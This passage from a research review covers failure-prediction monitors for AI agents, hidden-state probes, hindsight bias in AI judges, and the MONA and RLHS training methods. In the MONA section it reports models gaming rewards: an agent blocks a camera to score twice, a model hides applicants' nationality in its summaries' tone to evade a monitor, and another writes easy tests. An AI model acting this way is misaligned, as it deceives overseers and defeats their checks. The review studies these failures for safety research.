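| SkillsBench (mixed tasks) | 74% | 6% | 70% | 56% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 96% | 22% | 88% | 62% |

The actual false alarm rate was between 7% and 12%. On TerminalBench, the monitor with the unlimited horizon caught 88% of failures, often in the first half of the run. This seems incompatible with near-chance scores early in a run.

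However, the test mixes runs of different tasks, and Huang and colleagues made sure that every one of those tasks also appeared in the training set. TerminalBench has only 89 tasks, so the monitor trained on about 270 runs of each. File names, commands or a customer's request could reveal which task the agent is working on, and the monitor could then raise an alarm because most earlier attempts at that task had failed. The TerminalBench runs also come from 31 models of very different ability, so recognising a weak model's habits would also help the monitor predict failure.

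The results on τ²-Bench suggest how much this could matter. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed what appear to be the same 10,832 runs, divided by subject area, model and agent setup. They predicted each run's outcome only from the same agent's other attempts at the same task, and the median AUROC was 0.855. Huang and colleagues report a different measure, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a monitor trained on 70% of these runs had access to much of the same information.

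In another test by Huang and colleagues, a simpler monitor with no memory of the sequence of steps did slightly better on two benchmarks and slightly worse on the other two. This could mean that the warnings come largely from recognising the task, or that a single error message is often enough to predict failure. They acknowledge that they have not measured performance on unseen tasks or agents. A within-task score on their existing test runs would show how much of the early warning comes from the run itself rather than the task.

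### Monitors that look for the decisive mistake

Some monitors try to catch a mistake soon after the agent makes it, instead of predicting the outcome from the start. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to watch teams of agents work on maths, coding and research tasks. After each step, the model either lets the run continue or raises an alarm and identifies the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction could have prevented the failure.

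The smaller model identified the exact failure step in 59.5% of failed runs and raised a false alarm in 2.4% of safe ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the larger commercial models tested, found the step almost as often (54.0%) but raised false alarms in 43.2% of safe runs. When the smaller model detected a failure, its estimate of the step was off by 0.59 steps on average.

This monitor detects a mistake only after it appears in the run, though the alarm can still come well before the failure becomes obvious. The results don't show that it could have predicted the mistake one step earlier, and it is trained to let the run continue until the mistake appears.

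The data could support a comparison within tasks, because Zhang and colleagues created many of their failures by inserting a mistake into a successful run and letting the agents continue. They put each original run and its altered copies together in either the training or the test set. But their main scores pool all tasks, and inserted mistakes may be easier to spot than natural ones.

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, use a similar target for agents that operate websites. They label a failed run as failing only from the first serious error that the agent never corrects, and count all earlier steps as on track. Their monitor uses visible signs such as repeated actions and error messages, along with how consistent the agent's decisions are when it is asked the same question several times. Across five models and two benchmarks, the monitor's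 AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.85.

Pan and colleagues trained and tested their monitor on separate tasks, so it could not memorise which test tasks were hard. It could still learn which kinds of task were hard, and with roughly one run per model and task, there were no repeated attempts to compare. The labels may also have made prediction easier, because only the later part of a failed run counts as failing, so a monitor can get some predictions right based only on how long a run has lasted.

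### Where the evidence of failure appears

In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked three leading language models to read complete failed runs from five datasets and rate how relevant each turn was to the outcome. Three of the datasets contain conversations, such as customer-service chats, and the other two agent runs. Only 4.7% to 11.3% of turns had a high average rating. The first such turn came, on average, 59% to 84% of the way through the run.

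The raters knew that each run had failed, so hindsight may have influenced which turns they thought mattered. Human raters found a similar pattern in a sample of 50 runs. If this pattern is right, a monitor that relies on obvious signs of trouble could not give reliable warnings in the first half of most failed runs.

Baidya and colleagues built a monitor for this situation that combines an ordinary prediction from the run so far with the ten strongest pieces of evidence up to that point. A second component decides whether to raise an alarm or wait, and the operator can adjust how much accuracy to give up for an earlier alarm. The best accuracy at any setting was 79% on AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps, and 94% on ALFWorld, where they carry out household tasks in a text-based world.

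The monitor needs an estimate of how far a run has progressed. Measuring progress against the run's final length could have introduced the same leak as cutting runs at a fraction of that length. Baidya and colleagues instead divided the current step by the 90th-percentile run length for each dataset. They used the true length only afterwards, to report how early each alarm had come. Their accuracy figures pool all the runs in a dataset, so readers can't tell from them whether the monitor detects failing runs or just hard tasks.

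### Which disagreements remain

Much of the conflict arises because the scores measure different things. Li and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on BrowseComp after sorting the questions by how often one model had answered them correctly. Just before the last change of direction, the AUROC of that model's confidence was 0.49 for hard questions, 0.54 for medium ones and 0.57 for easy ones, close to the 0.50 to 0.55 that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found for early monitors within tasks. PrefixGuard's early alarms are compatible with both results if they rely mainly on information about the tasks and agents. The monitors that look for a decisive mistake operate later, after some of the evidence has appeared.

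The kind of task may also matter. Li and colleagues tested three of their models on TerminalBench, where agents work by typing commands. The table gives the AUROC of stated confidence.

| Model | Web research, halfway | Web research, end | TerminalBench, halfway | TerminalBench, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

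Mistakes on the command line may have longer-lasting effects than mistakes in a web search. An agent can abandon a bad search without having changed anything, but a command may change files that every later step depends on. Agents also changed direction in only 50% of runs on TerminalBench, compared with 87% on BrowseComp.

This explanation is plausible, but the TerminalBench scores pool 89 tasks of different difficulty. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues held the task fixed, early predictions about coding agents were close to chance. Early prediction may therefore appear to work better on command-line tasks partly because agents are less confident on the harder ones.

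The choice of signal matters as well. Li and colleagues had a second model, GLM-5.1, monitor GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs for signs such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, the monitor's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. By the end, the agent's confidence did better, at 0.93 against 0.81. So an outside monitor can be more informative than stated confidence early in a run, although its predictions may also partly reflect how hard the question is.

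### When a correct alarm makes things worse

An accurate failure predictor can still lower an agent's success rate. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a study by Vasudev and colleagues in which a critic predicted failures well on recorded runs but reduced success when it was allowed to intervene. Its interventions disrupted runs that would otherwise have recovered.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a monitor interrupts 100 runs and is right about 90 of them. Most of the 90 may be beyond help, so an interruption rescues only three. If it also derails half of the ten healthy runs, the agent loses five successes and gains three. More generally, if p is the share of correct alarms, r the chance of rescuing a failing run and d the chance of derailing a healthy one, an interruption raises the success rate only if

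p × r > (1 − p) × d.

Tests on recorded runs measure p but not r or d, because nobody intervened. They can also leave out the runs on which interruptions do the most harm. Zhang and colleagues removed successful runs that contained invalid tool calls or steps that strayed from the goal, and discarded altered runs in which the agents had overcome the inserted mistake. This makes the labels cleaner, but the false-alarm rate of 2.4% is then weak evidence of how often agents that make mistakes and recover would be flagged.

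An agent's stated confidence halfway through a web search would be a particularly poor reason to intervene. If the averages in *Last Step Matters* described a single set of 100 runs, 38 would succeed, and the alarm set at 90 would wrongly flag about 33 of those 38.

Li and colleagues compared two ways of acting on an agent's low confidence. One pauses the agent during the run and tells it to reconsider whenever its confidence falls below 80. The other lets the agent finish and, if its final confidence is below 90, starts again with a warning that the previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave more correct answers with both models tested on all three benchmarks. Restarting uses the agent's confidence at the end of the run, when it is most informative, and never interrupts a run that is about to recover. But it suits tasks like web research, where a failed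 attempt wastes only time and tokens. It can't undo an email the agent has already sent or a file it has deleted.

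## Reading a model's answer from its internal states

Most of the monitors in the previous section used an agent's text. Anyone who runs the model themselves can also look at its internal states, which might give an earlier warning of a wrong answer or might only reveal the words the model is about to write.

### How a probe works

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a model's internal states (also called hidden states or activations) as input. To build one, researchers run the model on many questions and save its internal states at chosen points in the text. They label each saved state with something they find out later, such as the model's final answer or whether that answer was correct. They then train the probe to predict the label and test it on other questions, without changing the model. A model computes its states layer by layer, so researchers also have to choose which layers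 to read.

A probe's good score shows that the model's internal states contain information that predicts the label, but not what that information is or whether the model uses it. Suppose a model is working out which of five suspects committed a crime, and a probe predicts "Clara" just before the model writes that name. The model may have already settled on Clara, or it may only be about to consider her. If the model later answers "Clara", the prediction counts as a correct early forecast in both cases.

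### Predicting correctness before the answer

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* that a probe can predict whether an answer will be correct before the model writes it. Models often reach several intermediate answers while reasoning, so the researchers split the reasoning into passages, each ending in one of these answers. For an 8-billion-parameter model on competition maths problems, the probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a passage, 69% halfway and 74% at the 95% point, and it peaked at 79%. Most of the improvement came in the first and last tenths of the passage.

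About 77% of the intermediate answers in this dataset were correct, so always predicting "correct" would have been roughly as accurate as the probe at its best. This imbalance makes plain accuracy a poor measure, and Zhang and colleagues weighted the training to correct for the imbalance. The probe did separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.84 at the end of a passage.

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, reports that a probe predicted whether a model would answer correctly with an AUROC of 0.84 after only four tokens of reasoning. Half of the 1,500 maths problems were easy and half were hard. The main model solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a predictor that knew only which half a problem came from would have an AUROC of about 0.77. The probe had detected more than that, because its AUROC was still 0.77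 within the easy half and 0.72 within the hard half. But each half mixed two levels of difficulty, which the probe may have detected. David also stopped every answer at 512 tokens, so the probe may partly have predicted which solutions would be short enough to finish.

The probe's accuracy seemed to fall later in the reasoning. David attributes this to a changing sample, because only 566 of the 1,500 examples reached 512 tokens and most of those were hard.

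### Early answers on easy questions

Other probes predict which answer the model will give, whether or not it is correct. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to predict this answer partway through the reasoning of two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained a probe on the internal states, cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once (forced answering), and asked a second model to infer the answer from the text so far.

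On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test that mostly requires recall, the probe and forced answering predicted the final choice well from the start of the reasoning, long before the text revealed it. Asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe had assigned the eventual answer a probability above 90% from the end of the question onward. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, all three methods were much less accurate at the start and improved gradually.

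Averaged over the whole response, the probe was 88% accurate on MMLU-Redux. An identical probe trained on random labels was 28% accurate, about chance for four options, so the probe was not computing the answers itself. Forced answering is more direct evidence, because the model itself gives the same answer when stopped early. It also makes it unlikely that GPQA-Diamond looked different only because the researchers had trained the probe on MMLU-Redux.

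Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced models to answer after every sentence of their reasoning to find where the answer settles. They left out questions the models could answer correctly without reasoning. In the remaining cases, confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, after which the answer stayed the same. That sentence often came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning for Gemma 4 and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b.

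They then altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning. The final answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the jump, compared with 95% when they changed numbers after it. The 95% figure is somewhat inflated because the model could still read the intact earlier reasoning. Locating the jump this way requires the complete run, so a live monitor would need a probe to estimate it.

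A probe can't read some answers from a model's internal states until the model has nearly finished working them out. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a digit appeared an odd or even number of times in a sequence. When a model had counted all but the last digit, the probe gave the eventual answer a probability of 0.51, which is about chance. After the last digit, the probability was 0.94 for one model and 0.97 for another. On easier knowledge questions, Xu and colleagues found an early signal, but it was less accurate than having the model answer without any reasoning. How early a probe can work therefore depends heavily on whether the model can recognise the answer or has to compute it.

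### Two readers at the same position

None of these studies compared the final answer with the words the model was about to write at the same point. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, November 2026) made that comparison by training two probes, which it calls readers, on the same internal states. One predicted the next candidate the model would name, and the other predicted its final answer.

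They used constructed logic puzzles in which each candidate appears once and in the same role, so the presentation doesn't give the answer away. In each run that ended in the correct answer, they found the first time the model named a wrong candidate before it had named the right one, and read the internal state just before that name. The next name and the final answer always differ at these positions, so one prediction can't be right about both.

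| Model | Next candidate named | Chance | Final answer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.966 | 0.234 | 0.221 | 0.186 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 | 0.244 | 0.240 | 0.192 |

Each score is the share of predictions that were correct. Chance is higher for the next name because a reader could learn to rule out the correct candidate, leaving one fewer option. For Qwen3.5-4B, the reader for the next name beat chance by 0.732. The reader for the final answer beat it by 0.035, below the researchers' threshold for detection. With 353 puzzles, the test could have missed a weak signal for the final answer.

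Han and colleagues also measured how the final answer becomes readable as Qwen3.5-4B approaches its conclusion. The probe scored 0.182, which is chance, sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion. The score rose to 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before, then fell to 0.389 two tokens after. An evaluator who reported only the peak would be reporting accuracy at a lead time of one token.

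The pattern also appears before the last layer, where the model has to produce the next word. From layer 20 of 32 upwards, the next name could be read with at least 0.906 accuracy, while accuracy for the final answer stayed near chance.

### The opposite result in Qwen3-8B

Han and colleagues then ran a similar comparison on Qwen3-8B, using rules they had fixed before generating the data, and got the opposite result. The model answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU with its thinking mode enabled, so it wrote long reasoning before replying. Averaged over 467 questions, the reader for the final answer beat a constant guess by 63 percentage points, and the reader for the next option mentioned beat it by 23.

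The reader predicted the final answer before the model had mentioned any option, scoring 40 points above the constant guess, so it was not just copying visible text. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the reader predicted the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time, which indicates that it was tracking the model's choice rather than the correct answer.

The 40-point gap between the two targets exaggerates the difference in stored information, because the final answer stays the same throughout a run while the next option keeps changing. Even a predictor that always guessed the best single letter for each question would get only 58% on the next option. After Han and colleagues adjusted for how much each reader could have improved, the final answer still scored higher.

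The two experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Next candidate more readable | Final answer more readable |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen3.5-4B, Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
| Task | Constructed logic puzzles | Multiple-choice knowledge questions |
| Thinking mode | Off, with reasoning requested in the prompt | On |
| Positions read | Just before the first wrong candidate | Every point in the reasoning where the next option differs from the final answer |
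| Reader's input | The state at one position | The states from all the text so far |
| Runs included | Correct only | Correct and incorrect |

Han and colleagues tried to separate these factors by testing Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-8B on both tasks with the second method. The attempt failed on the puzzles because the reader for the next candidate did not train reliably for either model. Qwen3.5-4B produced results on MMLU, where the final answer was again more readable, by 36 points at the more reliable of two layers. That run was exploratory because the researchers changed its rules after a training check failed.

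If the exploratory result holds, the choice of model can't fully explain the difference, because Qwen3.5-4B showed both patterns. The task is a plausible cause, since a model may recognise the answer to a knowledge question at once, as Boppana and colleagues found, but has to work through a puzzle before there is any answer to read. However, the reader and the positions changed along with the task, so the cause remains unknown.

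Position can matter even when a probe predicts correctness rather than a name. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) looked for the step at which a wrong solution became unrecoverable by having the model continue many times from different points. These steps tend to come late, and no single probe located them better than a rule that used only the solution's length to predict a late step. The researchers then compared each unrecoverable step with others at a similar relative position in the same solution. A correctness probe's confidence was lower at the unrecoverable step in the 8-billion-parameter model, but they detected no difference in the 4-billion-parameter model.

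### Text that doesn't yet contain the answer

A probe can't show foresight if the text it covers already states the conclusion. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) found this problem in his own earlier work on a 2.6-billion-parameter model. He had cut each response just before the line marked "final answer" and described the probe's predictions as coming before the answer. When he checked 1,557 responses to a set of logic questions, he found that 56% stated the correct conclusion before that line.

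On a set of school maths problems, he had tried to prevent this by also cutting the text wherever the correct number first appeared. But where he cut depended on whether the response contained the correct number, so the cut could help reveal which responses were right.

For a new test, Kirin read only the first 48 tokens of each response and used a detector to exclude responses that already stated an answer. He fixed the detector and its thresholds before generating the data, and chose the 48-token cutoff without looking at which responses were correct. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a predictor based on the probabilities the model gave to its own words. The detector missed one answer format in 15 responses, but excluding them did not reduce the probe's advantage.

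### Two attempts at the same question

Even with text that doesn't contain the answer, a probe may only be recognising hard questions. Kirin tested this on 1,164 further logic questions. Word probabilities combined with simple facts about the question, such as its length and the number of reasoning steps it needed, had an AUROC of 0.681, compared with 0.683 for the probe. Combining all of these with the probe gave 0.734, an improvement that could be due to chance.

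*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) recommends a similar baseline, trained only on features of the question such as its topic, length and keywords. In the paper's example, a test combines easy questions about the past with questions about events after the training cutoff, so a probe can seem to predict correctness just by detecting that a question mentions 2025.

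Comparing several attempts at the same question rules out differences in difficulty, as it did for the agents in the previous section. Kirin paired correct and incorrect responses to the same question, and the probe scored the correct one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. The baseline, which used word probabilities and question features, did so in 52%. This is some of the best evidence that the early states contain information about how a particular attempt will turn out.

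The probe may simply have been detecting responses that would reach an answer quickly. In most pairs, the incorrect response reached its answer sooner. Over a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe was right in 76% of the pairs where this was so and in 52% of the others. A language model trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, which means that much of the signal was also in the visible text. Similar tests on school maths problems and on a related model were inconclusive, at 53% and 57%.

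Subhnil and colleagues also found that reading internal states added little to reading the text. On finished solutions, their probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.81, while a classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked or reversed its own work, reached 0.77 to 0.78. An operator may be better off with a text monitor of similar accuracy, since it doesn't need access to the model's internals.

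### Planting a signal to test the probe

A low score can mean that the answer isn't in the internal states or that the probe can't detect it. To tell these apart, Han and colleagues added a known signal for the correct candidate to the states from their puzzles and retrained the probe. For Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy on the final answer was 0.975 with the signal at full strength, 0.317 at a tenth, 0.249 at about a thirtieth, and 0.221 with no added signal. The probe could therefore have detected a fairly weak signal of this kind, which makes the low score better evidence that the answer isn't in the states.

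The test covers only signals that resemble the planted one, and the model could represent its answer in some other form. The test must also be repeated for each task. On a public set of logical-deduction problems, the reader could not detect the planted signal at a tenth of full strength, so a low score for the final answer on those problems is weaker evidence that the answer is absent.

Han and colleagues checked the reader for the next candidate in two other ways. They trained it on shuffled labels, and they applied it at random positions elsewhere in the same run. Both scores should fall to about chance, and on the puzzles they did. In a separate experiment with lettered options, the reader trained on shuffled labels still scored 0.426, when chance was a third, because models tend to discuss options in order. They did not count that experiment as support for their main result.

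### Changing the internal states

Probes can't show whether the information they find affects the answer, so some researchers alter the model's internal states and check whether the answer changes. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained probes that predicted the final answer before the model had begun its reasoning. They then shifted the internal states in the direction the probe had learned, and the model changed its answer. In some cases it justified the new answer with false statements or with reasoning that did not support it. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy alone that the model commits to an answer early.

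In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied single hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning into a second run where it had to answer immediately. On average, 17% of the states from one model and 28% from another led to the correct answer, sometimes even when the original reasoning had ended in a wrong one, so the model could use the information in those states. The test doesn't show when the model settled on an answer, because a state from just before the answer appears in the text might also pass.

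Han and colleagues' own attempt to shift the states failed. It changed none of 400 answers, even when the model was about to give its answer, so they drew no conclusion from it. In a later exploratory test, they replaced the state before one candidate's name with the state from before another's. The model then named the other candidate in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% when they replaced nothing. This shows that a state can strongly control the next words while the final answer almost always stays the same. It doesn't prove that the next name has no influence on the answer, because they had not decided beforehand how small a change would count as no effect.

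## Judging plans before or after the outcome

Someone who rates a plan after learning how it ended may be rating the ending more than the plan, much as a probe can appear to predict an answer that the text already contains. Developers reward AI systems according to such ratings, so the problem affects training as well as evaluation. Two training methods from 2025 take opposite approaches. MONA has an overseer rate each action before seeing its consequences, while RLHS shows the evaluator simulated consequences before the rating.

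### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to overestimate, after learning an outcome, how predictable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*. People read an account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the probability of four possible endings. Those who did not know the ending gave a British victory about 34% on average, and those who had read that the British won gave it about 57%. Fischhoff told other groups that the war had ended differently, and each group tended to rate the ending it was told as more likely. In a second experiment, he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still overestimated how much they would have foreseen.

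People can review a failure without hindsight bias. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark on biased news writing, counts a claim that a policy's failure was obvious from the beginning as hindsight bias, but not an article saying that analysts were divided at the time and that the critics turned out to be right.

*Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by its result, even when the judge knows everything the decision-maker knew. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey studied it in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), using medical decisions and gambles. In one case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but some patients die from the operation. His physician goes ahead, and participants rate that decision from −3 (very bad) to 3 (excellent).

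*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, repeated this question. The average rating was 1.66 when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when the patient died, even though the stated death rate was 8% in the first version and 2% in the second. A later wave of the survey found a similar gap, 1.64 against 1.04. Baron and Hershey also asked some of their participants whether outcomes should count in such ratings. These participants said no, but outcomes affected their ratings anyway.

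### What one result can show

Suppose someone wins $10 if a fair die lands on one to five, and loses $10 if it lands on six. The bet is worth $6.67 on average, but it loses one time in six. A loss is no reason to think worse of the decision to bet, because everyone knew the odds beforehand.

Nobody knows the exact odds that an AI agent's plan will succeed, so the result is legitimate evidence about the plan's quality. Suppose half of an agent's plans are careful and succeed 80% of the time, and half are careless and succeed 60% of the time. After one failure, the probability that the plan was careless rises from 50% to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or 67%, which leaves a 33% chance that it was careful.

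A judge who ran one careful plan and one careless plan and compared the results would prefer the careful one 32% of the time and the careless one 12% of the time. In the other 56%, both plans would succeed or both would fail. After a hundred runs of each, the careful plan would almost certainly have more successes. A judge shows outcome bias by giving a single result more weight than such weak evidence deserves, or by giving it any weight when the judge already knows each plan's odds of success.

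### Hindsight bias in AI models

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested six model configurations for hindsight bias. He published his hypotheses and methods in October 2026, before collecting the main data. The test used 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. A situation of this kind might be a glass falling on a stone floor, where it could break or bounce. The models estimated the probability of each outcome under three conditions:

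- before learning what happened
- after learning that the outcome had happened, with an instruction to set it aside and predict from the situation alone
- after learning that the outcome had happened, with the same backward-looking question but no instruction to set it aside

Each answer came from a new conversation, so a model could not repeat an earlier estimate. Jhang reported each of the two outcomes in turn, which avoids the bias of reporting only the more likely one. The table shows how many percentage points the average estimate moved towards the reported outcome after disclosure. A negative number means it moved away.

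| Model | Shift with the instruction | Shift without it |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | 49.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | −7.8 | 46.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −2.3 | 46.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | −1.9 | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −3.2 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | −4.0 | −3.1 |

The last column adds together two of Jhang's estimates, the shift with the instruction and the further change when he removed it. He preregistered a test of that further change only for Sonnet (3.9 points) and high-effort Gemini (0.9 points), and it was statistically significant for both. The other models' results are descriptive.

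Without the instruction, three of the models moved by 46 to 50 points, about twice as far as Fischhoff's readers did for the British victory. But these models may have treated the backward-looking question as one about the probability of an event known to have happened. When Jhang disclosed an outcome and repeated the original forecasting question, GPT-6.1 Sol gave that outcome a probability of 100% every time, which is reasonable once the outcome is known.

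Sonnet and high-effort Gemini shifted least, but that doesn't necessarily show good judgement either. They gave an average probability of only about 75% to outcomes that the prompt had just said were true. They may base their answers on the situation regardless of what else the prompt contains, which protects them from hindsight bias but would be a fault in other tasks.

With the instruction, no model moved towards the reported outcome by more than a rounding error, and most moved slightly away from it. Jhang does not identify the cause of this overcorrection. One possible cause is that the models had seen the situations, which come from a public dataset, in training. The instruction worked better here than for Fischhoff's participants or for models told to ignore outcomes they remembered from training. Perhaps a model can exclude a fact more easily when the prompt states exactly what it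 is.

The instruction's effect also depended on the answer format. When Jhang asked gpt-oss-120b for five weighted estimates instead of one, its shift with the instruction rose from 0.0 to 6.2 points. An evaluator who relies on such an instruction would have to test it with the exact prompt the judge will receive. These experiments also concern the probability of everyday events, and a model that estimates those without bias might still rate a plan by its result.

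### The same runs with and without a result

In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge rate the same 1,255 agent runs with and without information about their outcomes. In each run, an agent tried to write a test that would fail because of a known bug in real software. The researchers ran each finished test once on the faulty code and recorded whether it executed and whether it failed.

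A stricter outcome was hidden from both the agent and the judge. For a run to count as a success, its test also had to pass with the developers' fix in place, give the same result on a second run, and still fail after an unrelated change to the software. Only 208 runs (16.6%) met this standard.

The judge, Qwen3-32B, rated the quality of the work without being asked for a prediction. Its ratings separated the hidden successes from the failures with an AUROC of 0.728. Telling it the result on the faulty code raised the AUROC to 0.831, an increase of 0.103 (95% confidence interval 0.061 to 0.149). Showing it the developers' fix instead made no detectable difference.

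The increase does not mean the judge got better at assessing the agent's work. In 533 runs, the agent submitted nothing, or its test did not run or did not fail on the faulty code, so none of these runs could meet the hidden standard. A rule that checked only whether a run was one of these 533 would have an AUROC of about 0.75, higher than the judge's AUROC after reading the whole run.

An evaluator already knows that result, so repeating it in a rating adds nothing. Yan and colleagues predicted the hidden outcome from the known result and the cost of the run. Adding the judge's blind ratings raised the AUROC by 0.050, and adding the informed ratings raised it by 0.056. With the known result already included in the prediction, almost all of the apparent improvement from telling it to the judge disappeared.

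This experiment shows that knowing the result can change an AI judge's ratings and make the judge look more perceptive than it is. It does not quite test outcome bias, because the results were true and were some evidence of the work's quality. A closer equivalent of the bypass question would give judges identical runs and report success or failure at random. Any difference in the ratings would then come from the reported outcome alone.

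A complete record can also give a judge an unfair advantage, even if it does not state the outcome. In *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), language models could select three further facts about a patient before making a diagnosis. On 181 cases, they were right 33.1% of the time when they chose the facts step by step, and 73.5% when they could see everything in the case except the diagnosis as they chose. Much of the difficulty was knowing which facts to ask for. A reviewer with the complete file can easily see which test a doctor should have ordered, and may blame the doctor for missing something that became obvious only later.

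### MONA and judging beforehand

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, make the case for judging an action before its consequences. They want to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an AI system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and training makes those that lead to high reward more likely. The reward may arrive many steps later. In situation s_i, ordinary training favours the action a_i that maximises

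r(s_i, a_i) + E[γ r(s_{i+1}, a_{i+1}) + γ² r(s_{i+2}, a_{i+2}) + …],

where r is the reward for a step and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. An agent can therefore learn an early action whose only benefit is that it makes a later reward easier to exploit.

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It drops the later rewards and favours the action that maximises

r_I(s_i, a_i) + r_A(s_i, a_i).

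The first term is the immediate reward for the step. The second is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without observing the action's consequences. The agent can still learn a long plan, but only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer when the agent takes it.

In a small simulated world, an agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole, which earns it one point. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in. An ordinary agent learned to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole for two points. Under MONA, blocking the camera earns no immediate reward or approval, and the later points do not count towards it, so training does not reinforce the trick.

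Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on loan applications, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then accepted or rejected the application using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always matched the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70% of the time.

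The ordinarily trained model reached a score that should have been impossible without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. It wrote a favourable summary for a Welsh teacher whose income was slightly above her expenses, but when an otherwise identical teacher was English, it said the same finances needed careful consideration. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary model's score fell sharply. The MONA model's score stayed about the same, which shows that nationality did not affect its decisions.

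In this experiment, the MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, which with these data means giving up as much as 30 percentage points of accuracy. The designers wanted it to give up that accuracy, but in other tasks MONA would lose reward by missing good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought the move was a mistake and saw its value only later, so an overseer judging it in advance would probably have discouraged it.

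A model can receive less reward and still do better work. In another experiment, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were correct but too easy, which raised its reward while the programs remained poor. The model trained with MONA received less reward but wrote better programs, as measured by a separate set of thorough tests.

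These experiments show that MONA can block a particular kind of hack, but they provide less evidence about how good an overseer's foresight must be. The language models' tasks had only two steps, and the approval came from simple checks, such as whether a summary mentioned nationality. In the simulated world with the boxes, the researchers added random errors to the approval and found that with larger errors, the agent needed to take more of the later rewards into account to do the task well. Farquhar and colleagues consider MONA unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and present it as preparation for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

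### RLHS and judging afterwards

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines a different weakness, in how assistants are trained. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which favours answers that people rate highly. People who rate an answer immediately have to guess how useful it will be, and the answer itself influences their guess. An assistant can then earn better ratings by raising people's expectations instead of helping them.

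Liang and colleagues compare two estimates of an answer's value. The first averages the user's expected benefit over what the user believes about the world after the conversation. The second averages it over a separate model of the world that is not given the conversation. A false claim by the assistant can raise the first estimate but cannot change the facts used in the second.

The main test is a simulated shop. A customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and the assistant can see features of three products that are hidden from the customer. The customer's true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement. For buying a suitable product, it is the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid. Someone who pays $500 when the cheapest suitable television costs $400 therefore gets 0.8.

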